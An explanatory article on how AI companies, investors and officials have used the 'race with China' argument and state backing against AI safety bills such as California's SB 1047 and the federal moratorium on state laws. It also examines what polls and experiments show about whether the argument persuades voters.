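# How AI companies use competition with China and government backing against their critics

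## What is the "race with China" argument, and where did it come from?

The "race with China" argument, or race argument, is the claim that lawmakers and the public should reject a safety demand on American artificial intelligence companies because meeting it would slow them relative to China. Critics have demanded, for example, that companies publish their test results, admit outside auditors, forbid certain uses of their models, or build new ones more slowly. Most of these demands go to the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Since 2024 developers have combined the argument with defence contracts and public endorsement from the US government, which raises the question of whether critics can still make a company with that kind of support change course. Facebook's chief executive was already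 using a version of the argument in 2018, to oppose a break-up of his company.

*The National Security Case for Public AI* (Sitaraman and Pascal, 2024), by a law professor and a former White House official, describes the usual version of the argument in order to dispute it. In that version, the United States must rely on its leading companies to stay ahead in AI, so anything that restrains them, including regulation or an antitrust case, will cause the country to lose to China. Sitaraman and Pascal note one exception: large public spending on research, which the companies can later turn into products, does not count as a restraint.

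The legal scholar Abiri (2025) writes in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that the argument depends on three premises, all of which he considers false: that a lead won by speed lasts, that safety rules slow developers significantly, and that getting ahead without such rules makes the country safer on balance. Someone who regards China as a dangerous rival can still reject any of them, as American officials have done. Elizabeth Kelly, who directed the US AI Safety Institute under President Biden, said in 2024 that "safety enables trust, which enables adoption, which enables innovation". Sitaraman and Pascal cite her remark as typical of policymakers who wanted the country to lead in both safety and innovation.

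A national champion is a company that a government favours and protects because officials believe its success serves the nation. Sitaraman and Pascal tie the status to dominance and market power, so rules on market structure threaten it more than workplace law does, for example. State backing is the contracts, public endorsement and legal protection that such a company gets from the government. A company can make the race argument without having any of these, and its chief executive might appeal to the national interest before a hostile committee without winning any support.

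International relations scholars use the term "securitization" for presenting an issue as a threat to survival, so that emergency measures replace ordinary debate and rules. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde, whose 1998 book is a standard source for the idea, treated it as a speech act, which does something by saying it, as a promise does. The speaker still has to persuade an audience to lift the matter "above politics", in the words of E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory*, and the audience may refuse. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made this kind of speech act in the *Washington Post* in July 2024. He offered readers a choice between an AI future led by the United States and its allies and one controlled by authoritarian governments, and wrote that "there is no third option". People would normally decide whether a developer should publish its test results by weighing the advantages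 and disadvantages, but a reader who accepts Altman's framing has to ask first whether publication would help the authoritarians.

### How the argument works against a pressure campaign

A pressure campaign is an organised effort by outsiders or staff to change a company's conduct by threatening something the company needs. Campaigners can do this in five ways: persuading customers to leave, damaging the company's reputation, encouraging staff to refuse work or resign, pressing investors to withhold money, and asking lawmakers to restrict what the company does.

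An executive who answers a critic with the race argument shifts the burden of proof. The critic, who previously had to show only that a product was risky, must now also show that the proposed remedy would not help China, while the company seldom has to say how much the remedy would slow it down. The executive also portrays the critic as a danger to the country and the state as the company's ally, with its own stake in the outcome.

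The argument affects lawmakers most directly. The investor Marc Andreessen has said that policymakers who begin a conversation in favour of regulating AI come round to the need to "beat the Chinese" once he mentions China, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'*. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, made a similar point in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, saying, "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." These are the impressions of two people who work in that world, and nobody in either article measured how many votes the argument has changed, though lobbyists presumably wouldn't keep using it if they thought it useless.

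The help is more material with customers, because a boycott threatens revenue and a defence ministry that buys AI to keep up with China is unlikely to join one. According to Transformer, the Pentagon's request for AI money went from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Two contractors that had warned loudly about China won large deals. The data-analysis company Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale AI, which prepares training data, got a $249 million deal in 2022. Neither depends on the public for its sales, so a boycott would threaten them much less than a developer that sells chatbot subscriptions to millions of people.

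The race argument makes critics look unpatriotic. Responsible Statecraft reported that the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, paid for advertisements that called AI regulation "pro-China legislation". Staff hear that engineers who refuse military work leave the field to a rival. Mark Esper, then US defence secretary, urged technology companies in 2019 to work with the armed forces on AI and pointed to China's ambitions. Google employees had protested a year earlier against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract. Investors hear a promise that the government will not let the company go under. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, argued in 2025 that the race framing helps to make AI firms "not just too big, but too strategically important, to fail". An investor who believes that has less reason to worry about a protest. This account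 of the argument's effects on reputation, staff and investors is mostly inferred from what executives and officials say, and it needs testing against what employees and shareholders have done.

### The argument before 2024

American fear of losing an AI race dates from a Chinese government document. On 20 July 2017, China's cabinet, the State Council, issued *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), which directed ministries and provincial governments to build a "first-mover advantage" in the field. DigiChina published an English version, *Full Translation* (2017), by 1 August. The plan aimed for Chinese AI to match its competitors by 2020, lead the world in some fields by 2025, and make the country the "primary" centre of AI innovation by 2030, with an industry worth one trillion yuan, according to the OECD's *National New Generation AI Plan*. It also covers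 regulation, technical standards and ethical norms, which is at odds with later portrayals of China as a rival with no rules. Defence circles in Washington reacted quickly. Booz Allen, a contractor, and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, sponsored an article in *The Atlantic* that ranked the contest equal to the space race or above it.

In the same year, Altman reportedly warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that OpenAI could not keep up without billions of dollars of public money, according to Transformer's summary of a *New Yorker* investigation. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system that can match people across most kinds of mental work, and the Manhattan Project was the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales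 pitch". Kanchwala (2026) adds, in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government*, that intelligence agencies found no evidence of any such programme. Both accounts rely on the same *New Yorker* investigation, so neither corroborates the other. If the story is right, OpenAI's first recorded use of the Chinese threat was to ask for money rather than to resist regulation.

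Mark Zuckerberg used the race argument to defend Facebook on 10 April 2018, when senators questioned him after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He warned that consent rules for facial recognition could leave American companies behind Chinese ones. Senator Dan Sullivan, a Republican from Alaska, then invited him to agree that nobody could have built Facebook in China. According to the transcript in *Senator Sullivan* (2018), published by Sullivan's office, Zuckerberg answered that there were "some very strong Chinese internet companies", and Sullivan told him that he was supposed to say yes. Asked next whether Facebook was too powerful, Zuckerberg called the Chinese companies "a real strategic and competitive threat" that American technology policy should take into account. He also told Sullivan that he did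 not think all regulation was bad. A press photographer photographed his notes, which made the race argument more bluntly than his testimony did. Quartz's *Zuckerberg's talking points* reported that his prepared reply to "Break up FB?" was that US tech companies were a "key asset for America" and that breaking them up would strengthen Chinese companies.

Over the next four years the industry repeated the point against several bills. Sheryl Sandberg, Facebook's second-in-command, said in 2019 that China's large companies "are not going to be broken up". When the House of Representatives took up a set of antitrust bills in 2021, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook, published a paper calling them a danger to national security. It argued that the bills would force American firms to share data with foreign entities and would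 restrict their mergers but not those of foreign rivals. Twelve former security officials then made a similar argument in a letter, and *Politico* found that all of them had ties to organisations that big technology companies funded or were linked to. In 2022 a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce objected to a federal privacy bill, saying the country was "in a global race with China to lead the world in AI". The AI Now Institute collected these cases in April 2023 and concluded that a sporadic talking point had become an institutional position.

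The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence did more than any other institution to establish the "race with China" argument. Congress had set it up, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it. In their final report in 2021, the commissioners wrote that without action the United States "will likely lose its leadership position in AI to China in the next decade". They asked for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the military and commercial suppliers, and tighter controls on exports of chip-making equipment. They also warned that delaying the adoption of AI would "push all of the risk" onto the next generation of Americans. This warning explicitly shifts the burden of proof to those who want to wait, because it treats delay as the only source of danger. When the commission closed in October 2021, Schmidt and its director continued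 the work through a private body, the Special Competitive Studies Project, which recommended "non-regulatory approaches to governance" for AI.

But the commissioners also called the concentration of the AI industry in a few large firms a threat to American competitiveness, and described how those firms drained talent from start-ups and government. The Biden White House went further in July 2021 with an executive order that rejected "the tolerance of domestic monopolization" as an answer to foreign monopolies. Beijing's tighter antitrust enforcement against its own national champions, Alibaba and Tencent, also undercut Sandberg's comparison.

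### What critics said, and what motives can prove

Meredith Whittaker, a former Google employee who co-founded the AI Now Institute, was an early critic of the argument. In an interview that the institute reposted, she called it "a really convenient narrative" that drew on nationalism and an old fear of communism. She said it implied that regulation, accountability or a pause to consider ethics would be "counter to 'winning'". In May 2021, *China in Global Tech Discourse*, by Whittaker, Ahmed and Kak, argued that the "arms race" framing served to justify the growth of large technology corporations and defend them against calls for restraint. It said that people who used the framing treated any check on an American company as a gift to Chinese authoritarianism. It wanted critics to hold both countries' companies and governments to account, and complained that arguments about which state did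 worse things with technology distracted from the harm in each. The institute is a party to the dispute because it campaigns for regulation and sometimes for bans, but readers can use its record of who said what, and against which bill, without sharing its politics.

It is harder to tell how many of the people who warned about China meant it. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh concluded that people associated with the United States built and promoted almost the whole story of a race to superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites this conclusion and adds that some of them probably believe the story, while others may be exaggerating the threat. An article in Transformer that draws on work with Ó hÉigeartaigh likewise describes both "true believers with legitimate concerns" and people seeking contracts and looser rules. One person can also have both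 motives. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in a 2024 essay that the survival of the free world was at stake in AI, and soon afterwards started a hedge fund that invests in chips, energy and data centres. He may well believe what he wrote and also be making money from it.

Business interest seems to shape which policy a company prefers. Anthropic, which builds models, wants tighter controls on the chips that reach China. Nvidia, which sells chips, calls such controls "misguided" and says that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". Both companies cite the rivalry with China to support the policy that suits their business. A critic who points this out gives a reason to check the argument, but a self-interested claim that a rule would hand China the lead may still be correct.

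### When backing neutralises a campaign

The claim that state backing neutralises campaigns against AI companies is easy to accept on thin evidence. It is true of a campaign only if the campaign does the company no harm, wins no concession, and fails because of the backing. Harm includes lost subscribers, resignations, legal bills and new statutes. A concession counts even if it is partial or the company denies making it. The cause of failure matters because many campaigns fail for more ordinary reasons, such as too few people joining, a vague demand, or customers having nowhere else to go.

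Companies used the China argument against the antitrust bills of 2021 and 2022, and Congress did not pass them, but the bills might have failed anyway. The AI Now Institute counts the arms race among the key arguments that opponents used. But the White House had already rejected that argument in writing, and the industry's own paper raised other objections, including that the bills would hamper law enforcement and cybersecurity. An official who dropped a measure and gave China as the reason would be better evidence that the argument works. For government backing, better evidence would be a contract that made up for the customers a company lost to a boycott.

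## How has the argument been used against AI safety laws?

In the summer of 2024, opponents of California's SB 1047 warned that it would hand China the lead in AI. The bill would have been the first American law to make AI companies test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, objecting instead that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might prove as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. He also wrote in his veto message that he disagreed with people who thought a state had no role in regulating AI's implications for national security. Companies and officials have since used the argument about China against state AI laws in general, with more success in the White House than in Congress or the state capitals.

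### California's SB 1047

SB 1047, a bill from Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, would have applied to developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train. They would have had to take steps to keep a model from contributing to catastrophes such as a biological weapons attack, and could not have released one that still posed an unreasonable risk, according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. They would also have had to hire outside auditors. California's attorney general could have fined them 10 per cent of the cost of a model's computing power for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones, penalties that Andreessen Horowitz (2024) complained about in a letter to Wiener.

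Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with investments in nearly a hundred AI companies, including OpenAI, was also the loudest source of the China claim. It set up a website, stopsb1047.com, where it told Californians that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI development" and gave them a form letter to send to their representatives. In its own letter to Wiener, dated 2 August, the firm made seven specific objections, none of them about China. They concerned the cost threshold, criminal penalties, civil liability, California's economy, vague wording, the requirement that developers be able to shut a model down, and the effect on open-source models. The firm did write near the start that Chinese companies were catching up so quickly that this was "the worst time" to add burdens, and it mentioned China again when warning that developers might leave California for other states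 and countries. The relocation argument is weak with regard to China, because few American start-ups would move there to escape a California safety rule, and the firm itself noted that the US government classes China as a "country of concern". The firm seems to have used China as a slogan for voters while relying on legal arguments to persuade Wiener, who could change the bill.

In a letter to Wiener on 21 August opposing the bill, OpenAI (2024) said that it supported federal regulation that would keep the United States in the lead. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wanted federal rules rather than state ones to "protect America's AI edge", which Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* took to mean an edge over rivals such as China. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says California’s AI Safety Bill Will Hurt Innovation* (2024) reported that the company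 also warned of "broad and significant" implications for American competitiveness. Wiener replied the same day that OpenAI had not criticised any provision of the bill, according to a copy of his press release on Longterm Wiki. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's AI centre, and Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defence, also supported the bill. Their endorsements are some evidence, but not proof, that it would not have harmed the country's position.

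When The Nation (2024) surveyed the field in mid-August, no major AI company supported the bill, and Google and Meta opposed it unusually strongly. A legislative analysis listed Google as opposed unless the bill was amended, Meta as having "concerns" and IBM as opposed. Anthropic asked for changes and, after legislators had made many of them, told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, also came out in favour. The August amendments dropped the criminal penalties that Andreessen Horowitz had attacked. This suggests that legislators responded to objections they could address by amending the bill, which they could hardly do for someone who thought that any such rule helped China.

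Newsom had plenty of reasons besides China to veto SB 1047. Fortune (2024) put the China claim at the end of a list of complaints that began with vague wording and developers' fear of liability for what their customers did. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California, including Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, wrote to him about the bill on 15 August, and a later letter from House Science Committee Democrats names all eight. A coalition of trade groups and think tanks asked him for a veto, arguing that some of the bill's requirements went further than the European Union's AI Act (R Street Institute, *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*). A poll had found that 77 per cent of Californians supported the bill, so he wasn't simply following voters. *A16z’s Martin Casado says he doesn’t want to drive the AI regulation* (Brice, Fortune, 2024) credited Andreessen Horowitz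 with a "winning crusade". The firm may well have helped bring about the veto, but it used many arguments, and Newsom's message repeats none of its warnings about China.

### From the Senate hearings to the White House

Congress heard the argument before California did. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) sorted statements by theme from 15 hours of testimony, given at six hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. She found three ideas that industry witnesses raised and senators took up: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and "AI nationalism", the belief that American companies are building a technology that serves the country's values and interests. William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, told senators to balance the risks of misuse against "preserving the U.S. lead". Chris Coons, a Democrat from Delaware,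 worried that Chinese AI would reinforce the values of the Communist Party and asked how the United States could promote AI that strengthens open societies.

One witness, Rijul Gupta, chief executive of the start-up DeepMedia, warned senators against adopting "the Chinese model approach", by which he meant heavy state regulation. The race argument usually depends on Chinese companies being free of such rules. Witnesses who wanted less regulation could therefore cite China either as a competitor that would benefit from American rules or as a government that had regulated too much, without having to reconcile the two claims.

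Leach doesn't measure how often any of these ideas came up or whether they changed a vote, and she is openly critical of the industry. Her evidence also suggests that China was not always what stopped senators from considering stronger rules. Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, rejected a pause in AI development because he thought nobody would halt the "gold rush" among companies, an argument that would have applied even if China had no AI industry.

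Sam Altman testified at the first of these hearings, in May 2023, and suggested that a new federal agency should license the most powerful models. By 2025 OpenAI was asking for something very different. On 13 March it sent the White House its proposals for President Trump's AI Action Plan, warning that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030", as Abiri records. The company offered to work with the federal government voluntarily and argued that burdensome state laws would benefit China. It also cited the rivalry to support its requests for faster construction of data centres, more government use of AI, and looser copyright limits on training data. Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in the submission and found that OpenAI invoked it in every policy proposal. Google also appealed to a "global AI competition" in its submission.

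The count comes from an article based largely on *When the Chips are Down* (2026), an unpublished paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, one of whom wrote the article. The paper traces how technology companies and investors used the race story to obtain export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. The article discloses a possible bias, since Transformer's main funder is a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks that once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic. The cases show that companies used the argument widely and for different purposes. They are weaker evidence of how often it worked, because they were chosen for containing the argument and were not compared with similar lobbying that left China out.

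The White House published the AI Action Plan in July 2025. It opened by declaring a race for "global dominance" and called for fewer regulatory barriers, less regulation by the states, faster construction and more government purchases of AI, all of which OpenAI had wanted. But the administration already favored deregulation before OpenAI made its submission. Trump had revoked President Biden's executive order on AI two months earlier, on his first day in office. His AI adviser, David Sacks, defended that decision by pointing to the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released its R1 model on the day of the revocation. In February, Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the industry. OpenAI's submission therefore probably influenced the plan's details more than its direction.

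Altman testified again on 8 May 2025, at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing that the chairman, Ted Cruz of Texas, had titled "Winning the AI Race". He told senators that adopting European-style rules would be disastrous and that companies would struggle to comply with 50 different sets of state regulation. He asked for a single, light federal framework. House Republicans were about to propose a ban on state rules, though the committee had no safety bill before it.

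### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 House Republicans added a clause to Trump's budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI for ten years. The House passed it on 22 May. According to Abiri, supporters warned that the United States would lose the AI arms race to China without the moratorium. The head of the Meta-funded American Edge Project said that a "patchwork" of state laws would "give China an opportunity to surge ahead".

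This claim differs from the one on stopsb1047.com, which was about a single bill. Someone might accept that 50 conflicting laws would slow American companies and still want one strict federal law. The moratorium would have removed the state laws without replacing them with a federal one, so it went well beyond what the complaint about a patchwork could justify. Congress has usually replaced the state laws it overrides with a federal rule (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The Supreme Court has held that Congress may not bar states from legislating in a field unless it sets up a federal scheme that regulates private conduct there.

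On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium on state AI laws. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz, who had fought for the moratorium, voted to remove it once he had lost, and the fight had been closer in the days before. He had tied the moratorium to federal broadband money and agreed a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, but she backed out because she thought it left children and performing artists unprotected. Republican governors and state attorneys general from both parties had also objected to losing their states' laws.

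The vote is the clearest failure of the race argument so far. The moratorium had the support of the White House, the committee chairman and much of the industry, and Republicans who were as worried about China as anyone could have passed it without Democratic votes. But enough of them cared more about state laws on matters such as fake sexual images and the copying of singers' voices, which have little obvious connection to the rivalry with China. The House had accepted the clause as part of a budget bill of more than a thousand pages, so its vote is weak evidence of what members thought of the China claim.

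### Preemption after the vote

The moratorium's supporters kept seeking federal preemption, a federal measure that overrides state laws on the same subject. In September 2025, Cruz published a legislative framework that included the moratorium and proposed a SANDBOX Act, which would let the government suspend federal rules that AI companies identified as obstacles, according to Center for American Progress (2025). At an event that month where industry leaders disagreed about regulation and chip sales, he argued that beating China should take priority over regulation, according to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025).

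House Republican leaders then considered adding preemption to the annual defence bill. According to a news report posted by Tech Oversight Project (2025), a group that campaigns against the large technology companies, Cruz and the White House thought differing state rules were destroying innovation and "handing the 21st-century tech race to China". Party leaders, who dislike additions that cost the whole package votes, left preemption out, even though a defence bill should be the best place for that argument. Its readers are already thinking about military rivals, and Congress passes one every year.

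On 11 December 2025, Trump acted without Congress by issuing an executive order. In it, he said that the United States was in a race with adversaries for supremacy in AI and that American companies had to be free of cumbersome regulation to win it. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered onerous and withhold some broadband money from states that had them. He also asked his advisers to draft a federal law overriding state AI laws, but told them to leave state laws on child safety alone, presumably because of the July vote.

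The order comes closest to showing an official acting on the race argument and saying so, but the people around Trump had other reasons to dislike state regulation. Sacks was an investor in Meta, Amazon and xAI, and Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser on AI, had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz. It's also hard to say how much the order achieved, because a president can't repeal a state law. He can ask a court to strike it down or make it expensive for a state to keep, but companies still have to comply in the meantime.

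A lasting federal override of state AI laws needs Congress. A new moratorium outside the budget process would need the votes of seven Democratic senators to overcome a filibuster, as the Institute for Law & AI explained, so Republicans would have to offer them something in return. When members of the House discussed an AI bill in May 2026, a letter from Tech Oversight Project (2026) warned that preemption could threaten a Massachusetts law against deepfake revenge porn and state laws on the design of products for children. The group's June newsletter, *Preemption Poison Pills, Big Tech's Failing LGBTQ+ Safety Record*, said that federal standards should set a minimum and let states go further. The AI Now Institute's *Fight Federal Preemption to Preserve Local and State Authority over AI Regulation* raised a further objection, that preemption would help the administration push through data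 centres against local wishes. These campaigners did not have to win an argument about China, because they changed the question to which existing protections Congress would abolish.

Trump was still making the argument in September 2026. When he said that a smart president was the only guardrail AI needed, he also declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and said that the United States was leading China, according to a *New York Times* report cited in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*.

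### The state laws that passed

Newsom signed Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, exactly a year after vetoing the first, SB 1047. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state, and protect employees who raise concerns. Unlike SB 1047, it does not ban the release of models that are too risky, or require developers to hire auditors or be able to shut a model down. After the veto, Newsom appointed a panel of experts, who emphasized transparency in their June 2025 report. That explains much of why SB 53 was milder. Fear of China may have played some part, but the 2024 objections to liability and shutdown powers would have led to much the same result.

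Anthropic endorsed SB 53, saying that it would prefer a federal law but that AI would advance before Washington agreed on one. It also favours tighter chip controls on China, so its support shows that a company can take the rivalry seriously and accept state safety rules. OpenAI did not endorse the bill, and asked California to treat companies as compliant if they already met comparable federal or European standards.

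New York also passed a law, the RAISE Act. Trump, who said he was racing China, had threatened lawsuits and the loss of broadband money, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, days after his order. She had negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's law. OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support while still calling for a federal law, but a super PAC backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, campaigned against the law's sponsor, Alex Bores. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026).

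By May 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both backing Illinois's SB 315, which would require safety reports like those in California and New York, according to Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China*. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, called the approach "reverse federalism", in which similar laws in enough large states would in effect create a national standard. The companies preferred this partly because they doubted that Congress would set one, and they found the states' requirements acceptable.

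Lehane's position undercuts much of the patchwork argument, since states that copy one another's laws don't subject a company to 50 different sets of rules. It also makes it hard for OpenAI to claim that having to publish safety reports would make the country lose its lead. But a company that accepts reporting could still use the race argument against a stricter rule, such as the release ban in SB 1047.

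## Has the China message persuaded voters?

In August 2025, a month after the Senate struck out the moratorium on state AI laws, supporters of a single national law launched Leading the Future, a super PAC. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million (Gage, 2026, *The AI Factions*), which came from them personally rather than from OpenAI.

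It is unclear how much the group raised and spent. It claimed to have raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, but its main committee reported $50.3 million to the Federal Election Commission, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). Pledges and money held by affiliates may explain the gap. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* put the group's spending for the whole election at $54 million or more. Gage, who counted only what super PACs reported spending for or against candidates, found $27.9 million on the industry's side.

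Leading the Future faced a well-funded rival network, Public First, which wants stronger safeguards and says it spent more than $63 million. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm but barred the use of its money on elections, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). Voters in the most expensive races therefore heard from both sides, and AI money paid for much of the messaging on each side.

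Leading the Future supports Democrats through an affiliate called Think Big and Republicans through another called American Mission. A nonprofit affiliate, Build American AI, can run issue ads without naming its donors. In May 2026 WIRED reported that the campaign had offered influencers about $5,000 a video and supplied scripts, and that the payments were not disclosed. Besides the American Edge Project, Meta funds its own super PAC, partly to counter state regulation, according to Gold (2025) in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*.

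Leading the Future did not use China against every opponent. Popular Information's *The AI industry's $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections* described the group's first two television advertisements, which appeared in December 2025. One promoted Chris Gober, a lawyer running in a Republican primary in Texas, as a supporter of technology investment "so we can defeat China". It never mentioned AI, so viewers could agree with all of it and still want strict rules for AI companies. The other attacked Alex Bores, the Democrat who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, saying the law would "crush innovation" and cost the state jobs. It also claimed that groups funded by Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted cryptocurrency executive, were supporting Bores, which Popular Information called inaccurate.

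### Safety or staying ahead

Many Americans want their country to lead in AI. Of 3,488 adults surveyed in June 2026 for Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43 per cent thought this was extremely or very important and another 34 per cent thought it somewhat important. Republicans cared more than Democrats, and people over 65 were more than twice as likely as those under 30 to think it extremely or very important. But only 12 per cent thought the United States was ahead of China, while 36 per cent thought China was ahead. The race argument is usually that the United States must protect its lead, and few Americans think it has one. Someone who thinks China is ahead might still want looser rules to help the United States catch up.

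People can want their country to lead in AI without wanting fewer rules. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, reported a 2025 Gallup survey in which 79 per cent of adults thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, and 80 per cent wanted the government to keep rules for safety and data security even if development slowed. Gallup's partner was Eric Schmidt's Special Competitive Studies Project, which had no obvious wish to find this result, and that makes it more credible.

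Other pollsters have presented the choice differently. Fox News surveyed about 1,000 registered voters for each of two polls, *Voters say go slow on AI development* and *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026). Blue Rose Research, which tests messages that might help Democrats, surveyed 6,594 people for *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026). The AI Policy Institute, a research group concerned with advanced AI, surveyed 1,007 likely voters for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026).

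| Poll | The cautious option | The other option | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall, 2025 | Keep safety and security rules, even if development slows | Develop as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules | 80% to 9% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Develop AI carefully to manage risks | Advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% |
| Blue Rose Research, March 2026 | Help workers who lose jobs to AI, even if that limits company profits | Help companies outcompete the world, even if US jobs go | 58% to 20% |
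| Fox News, May 2026 | Protect the public interest | Promote innovation | 80% to 19% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Mandatory safety and security standards | No regulation | 78% to 8% |

The two Fox News results are almost identical, although only the December question, as reported, gave staying ahead of China as a reason to hurry. This suggests that mentioning China adds little support for moving quickly, but the comparison is rough because the questions differed in other ways and Fox asked them five months apart.

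America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, reached a somewhat different conclusion in an older survey. Without any mention of China, 66 per cent of respondents preferred to limit rapid AI development and 19 per cent to allow it. The group concluded that the prospect of Chinese leadership could "soften" support for restrictions, but that supporters of rapid development would still be a minority.

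The polling firm Change Research put the industry's claim to voters most directly. In April 2026 it asked 2,702 registered voters whether they wanted stricter rules even if that meant potentially giving up the lead to China, and a majority did, according to *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026). A year earlier the firm had asked about rules that would make American companies less competitive globally. Swartz reports that majorities in every party supported stricter rules in 2025, but for 2026 he claims only that more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it. Naming China may have reduced Republican support, though by then Trump had also spent a year arguing against regulation.

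Other changes in wording affect the answers more. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, support for federal oversight ranged from 59 to 78 per cent across eight questions. Support for banning local data centres was 57 per cent when the alternative was data centres without safety rules, but 38 per cent when the alternative was data centres with them. The institute says it set most options against their strongest objection, but its descriptions of the six main choices leave out China, the objection the industry uses most. An earlier poll, in 2024, did put the China argument to voters, and TIME reported that a large majority were sceptical of racing China without domestic rules.

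The Blue Rose question is a poor test of the race argument. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, criticizes the question for making respondents choose between helping workers and enriching companies. The objection is fair, since anyone who wanted America to outcompete the world also had to accept the loss of American jobs.

Shortly before the midterms, Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* reported an AP-NORC poll that let people rate priorities separately, without having to trade one for another. About 8 in 10 adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half thought the same about competing with China. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports a similar ranking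 in a poll for the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative workers with an interest in copyright rules.

### What people do after hearing the argument

A one-question poll can't distinguish people who have never heard an argument from people who have heard it and disagree. *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey of 1,202 adults by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, avoided this problem by giving everyone a briefing and the strongest arguments for and against each proposal, all checked by experts from both sides. Between 59 and 69 per cent found the arguments against regulation convincing, including the claim that too much caution would hurt innovation, while between 77 and 84 per cent found the arguments in favour convincing. After considering both sides, 79 per cent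 wanted the government to test AI systems that make important decisions about people's lives before anyone used them.

The same survey included a question about a treaty banning weapons that fire without human control. One argument against the treaty, similar to the race argument, was that restraint by the United States and its allies could give an advantage to enemies who used such weapons. Majorities of 60 to 64 per cent found the arguments against the treaty convincing, but 74 per cent still supported it, down from 81 per cent in 2024. Many people evidently accept that a rival might benefit and still want the rule. But a treaty is easier to accept than a domestic law because it is meant to bind the rival too.

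Focus groups suggest that competition with China matters to some conservatives. In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious asked liberal and conservative men and women to react to messages about AI while they listened. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes conservative men who worried that nothing would restrain China if the United States regulated itself. Most of them supported a binding international agreement. Focus groups cannot show how common this worry is.

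*AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a 2019 report on American attitudes, describes a randomised experiment on messages about an AI arms race. Respondents read different messages and then rated two statements, one calling for more US investment in military AI and the other for cooperation with China. Most of the messages, including one that urged the United States to stay ahead, made little difference, but a warning about the dangers of an arms race reduced agreement with more military investment by 27 per cent. This is evidence against the race argument's power to persuade, though the experiment concerned military spending rather than safety rules and took place before most Americans had used a chatbot. The researchers also thought that videos or opinion articles might have more effect.

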